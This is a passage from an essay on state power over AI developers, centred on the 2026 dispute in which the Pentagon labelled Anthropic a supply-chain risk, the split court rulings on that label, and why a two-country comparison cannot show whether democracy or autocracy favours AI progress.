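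India, Britain, the rest of Europe and the Gulf states are also expanding the state's role in AI, as Kalash points out in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, so the trend is not simply a case of America copying China. Kalash warns that a government could become an AI company's shareholder, customer and regulator at once, which would give it a reason to protect the company from competition.

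### The Defense Department and Anthropic

The American government went further in 2026, when it tried to punish Anthropic, a leading AI developer. The Defense Department had used Claude, Anthropic's model, under special terms since March 2025, according to the company's account in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. In September 2025, the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons.

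The talks failed early in 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply its technology. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that days later he instead declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth had based the declaration on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

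| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the department, by two votes to one |
| Main reason | The government unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it | The department could reasonably fear that Claude's built-in limits would disrupt military work |
| Result | Ends one designation and blocks the government-wide ban | Keeps Claude out of Defense Department work |

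The San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, found that the department had justified its decision with a four-page memo that came after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). The memo also relied on a claim that Anthropic could secretly access its models after delivering them, which the government later dropped. Lin noted that officials were meanwhile discussing how to use the company's new Mythos model in sensitive work, which made little sense if they feared sabotage.

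The Washington judges applied a different law and rejected the claim that the government had retaliated against Anthropic. They held that the law depends on what Anthropic does to Claude, so the company's good intentions made no difference. Trump had nominated both judges in the majority, and an earlier Republican president had nominated the dissenter, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

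Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

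### What courts, legislatures and the press can still do

A Chinese developer could not fight its government in this way. Chinese companies can sue local agencies and sometimes win, but the courts answer to the Communist Party, which also controls the legislature and the press. Alibaba accepted its 2021 fine without going to court. Beijing sometimes reverses a policy, as when it eased its campaign against technology companies, but no independent body can force it to.

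The American lawsuit also made information public. The court record included emails between Anthropic's chief executive and the official who had negotiated with the company, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*. Journalists can report what such records contain, and Congress can change the laws that Hegseth used.

These protections are slow and incomplete. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), and another company might have given in to avoid such losses. Courts also act only when someone sues, and Intel and Nvidia have little reason to challenge government deals they agreed to, even though some of the new investments rest on untested legal authority. That leaves Congress as the main check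 on such deals, and its power over the president is what V-Dem found had weakened most in 2025.

Tran suggests asking whether people can bring evidence of a mistake to a body that can correct it. The United States still does much better than China by that test. Tran cautions that English-language sources cover Chinese institutions unevenly, so a lack of known corrections doesn't prove that none happen.

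### Why two countries cannot settle the question

Most democracies and most autocracies have no frontier model, which suggests that other factors matter more than the political system. JPMorganChase considers hardware the clearest American advantage. Countries on friendly terms with the United States can get chips whatever their political system, as the Gulf monarchies show. Some of today's democracies also began building their chip industries before they democratized. Samsung began making memory chips in the early 1980s under a military-backed government, and TSMC opened in 1987, a few months before Taiwan ended martial law.

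*AI-tocracy* gives similar older examples. The Soviet Union excelled in aerospace and imperial Germany in chemistry, while American military research helped create the internet and the French state built a strong nuclear industry. In each case, a government badly wanted a technology and supported it for years, which both democracies and autocracies can do.

However, a political system may affect a country's wealth and alliances. Investors may put more money into American companies because they trust American courts, and the Netherlands and Japan may find it easier to cooperate with another democracy on export controls. A comparison that controlled for money and chips would then also remove part of the effect of democracy.

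With only two leading countries, nobody can separate these influences. One could write the American lead as

lead = effect of compute + effect of political systems + effect of everything else.

The Institute for Progress observed a US lead of 6.5 months but expected 13 from compute alone, so regime type and everything else must together favour China by 6.5 months. The observed lead would fit equally well if democracy gave the United States three months and everything else favoured China by 9.5, or if autocracy gave China three months and everything else favoured it by 3.5.

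The American decline on V-Dem's index allows a comparison over time, but chip rules, investment and the models also changed in the same period. The face-recognition studies had a better design because they compared hundreds of Chinese prefectures. But those prefectures had the same national government, so the studies can't isolate the effect of autocracy. Police in democracies buy face recognition too, and their contracts might help suppliers just as much.
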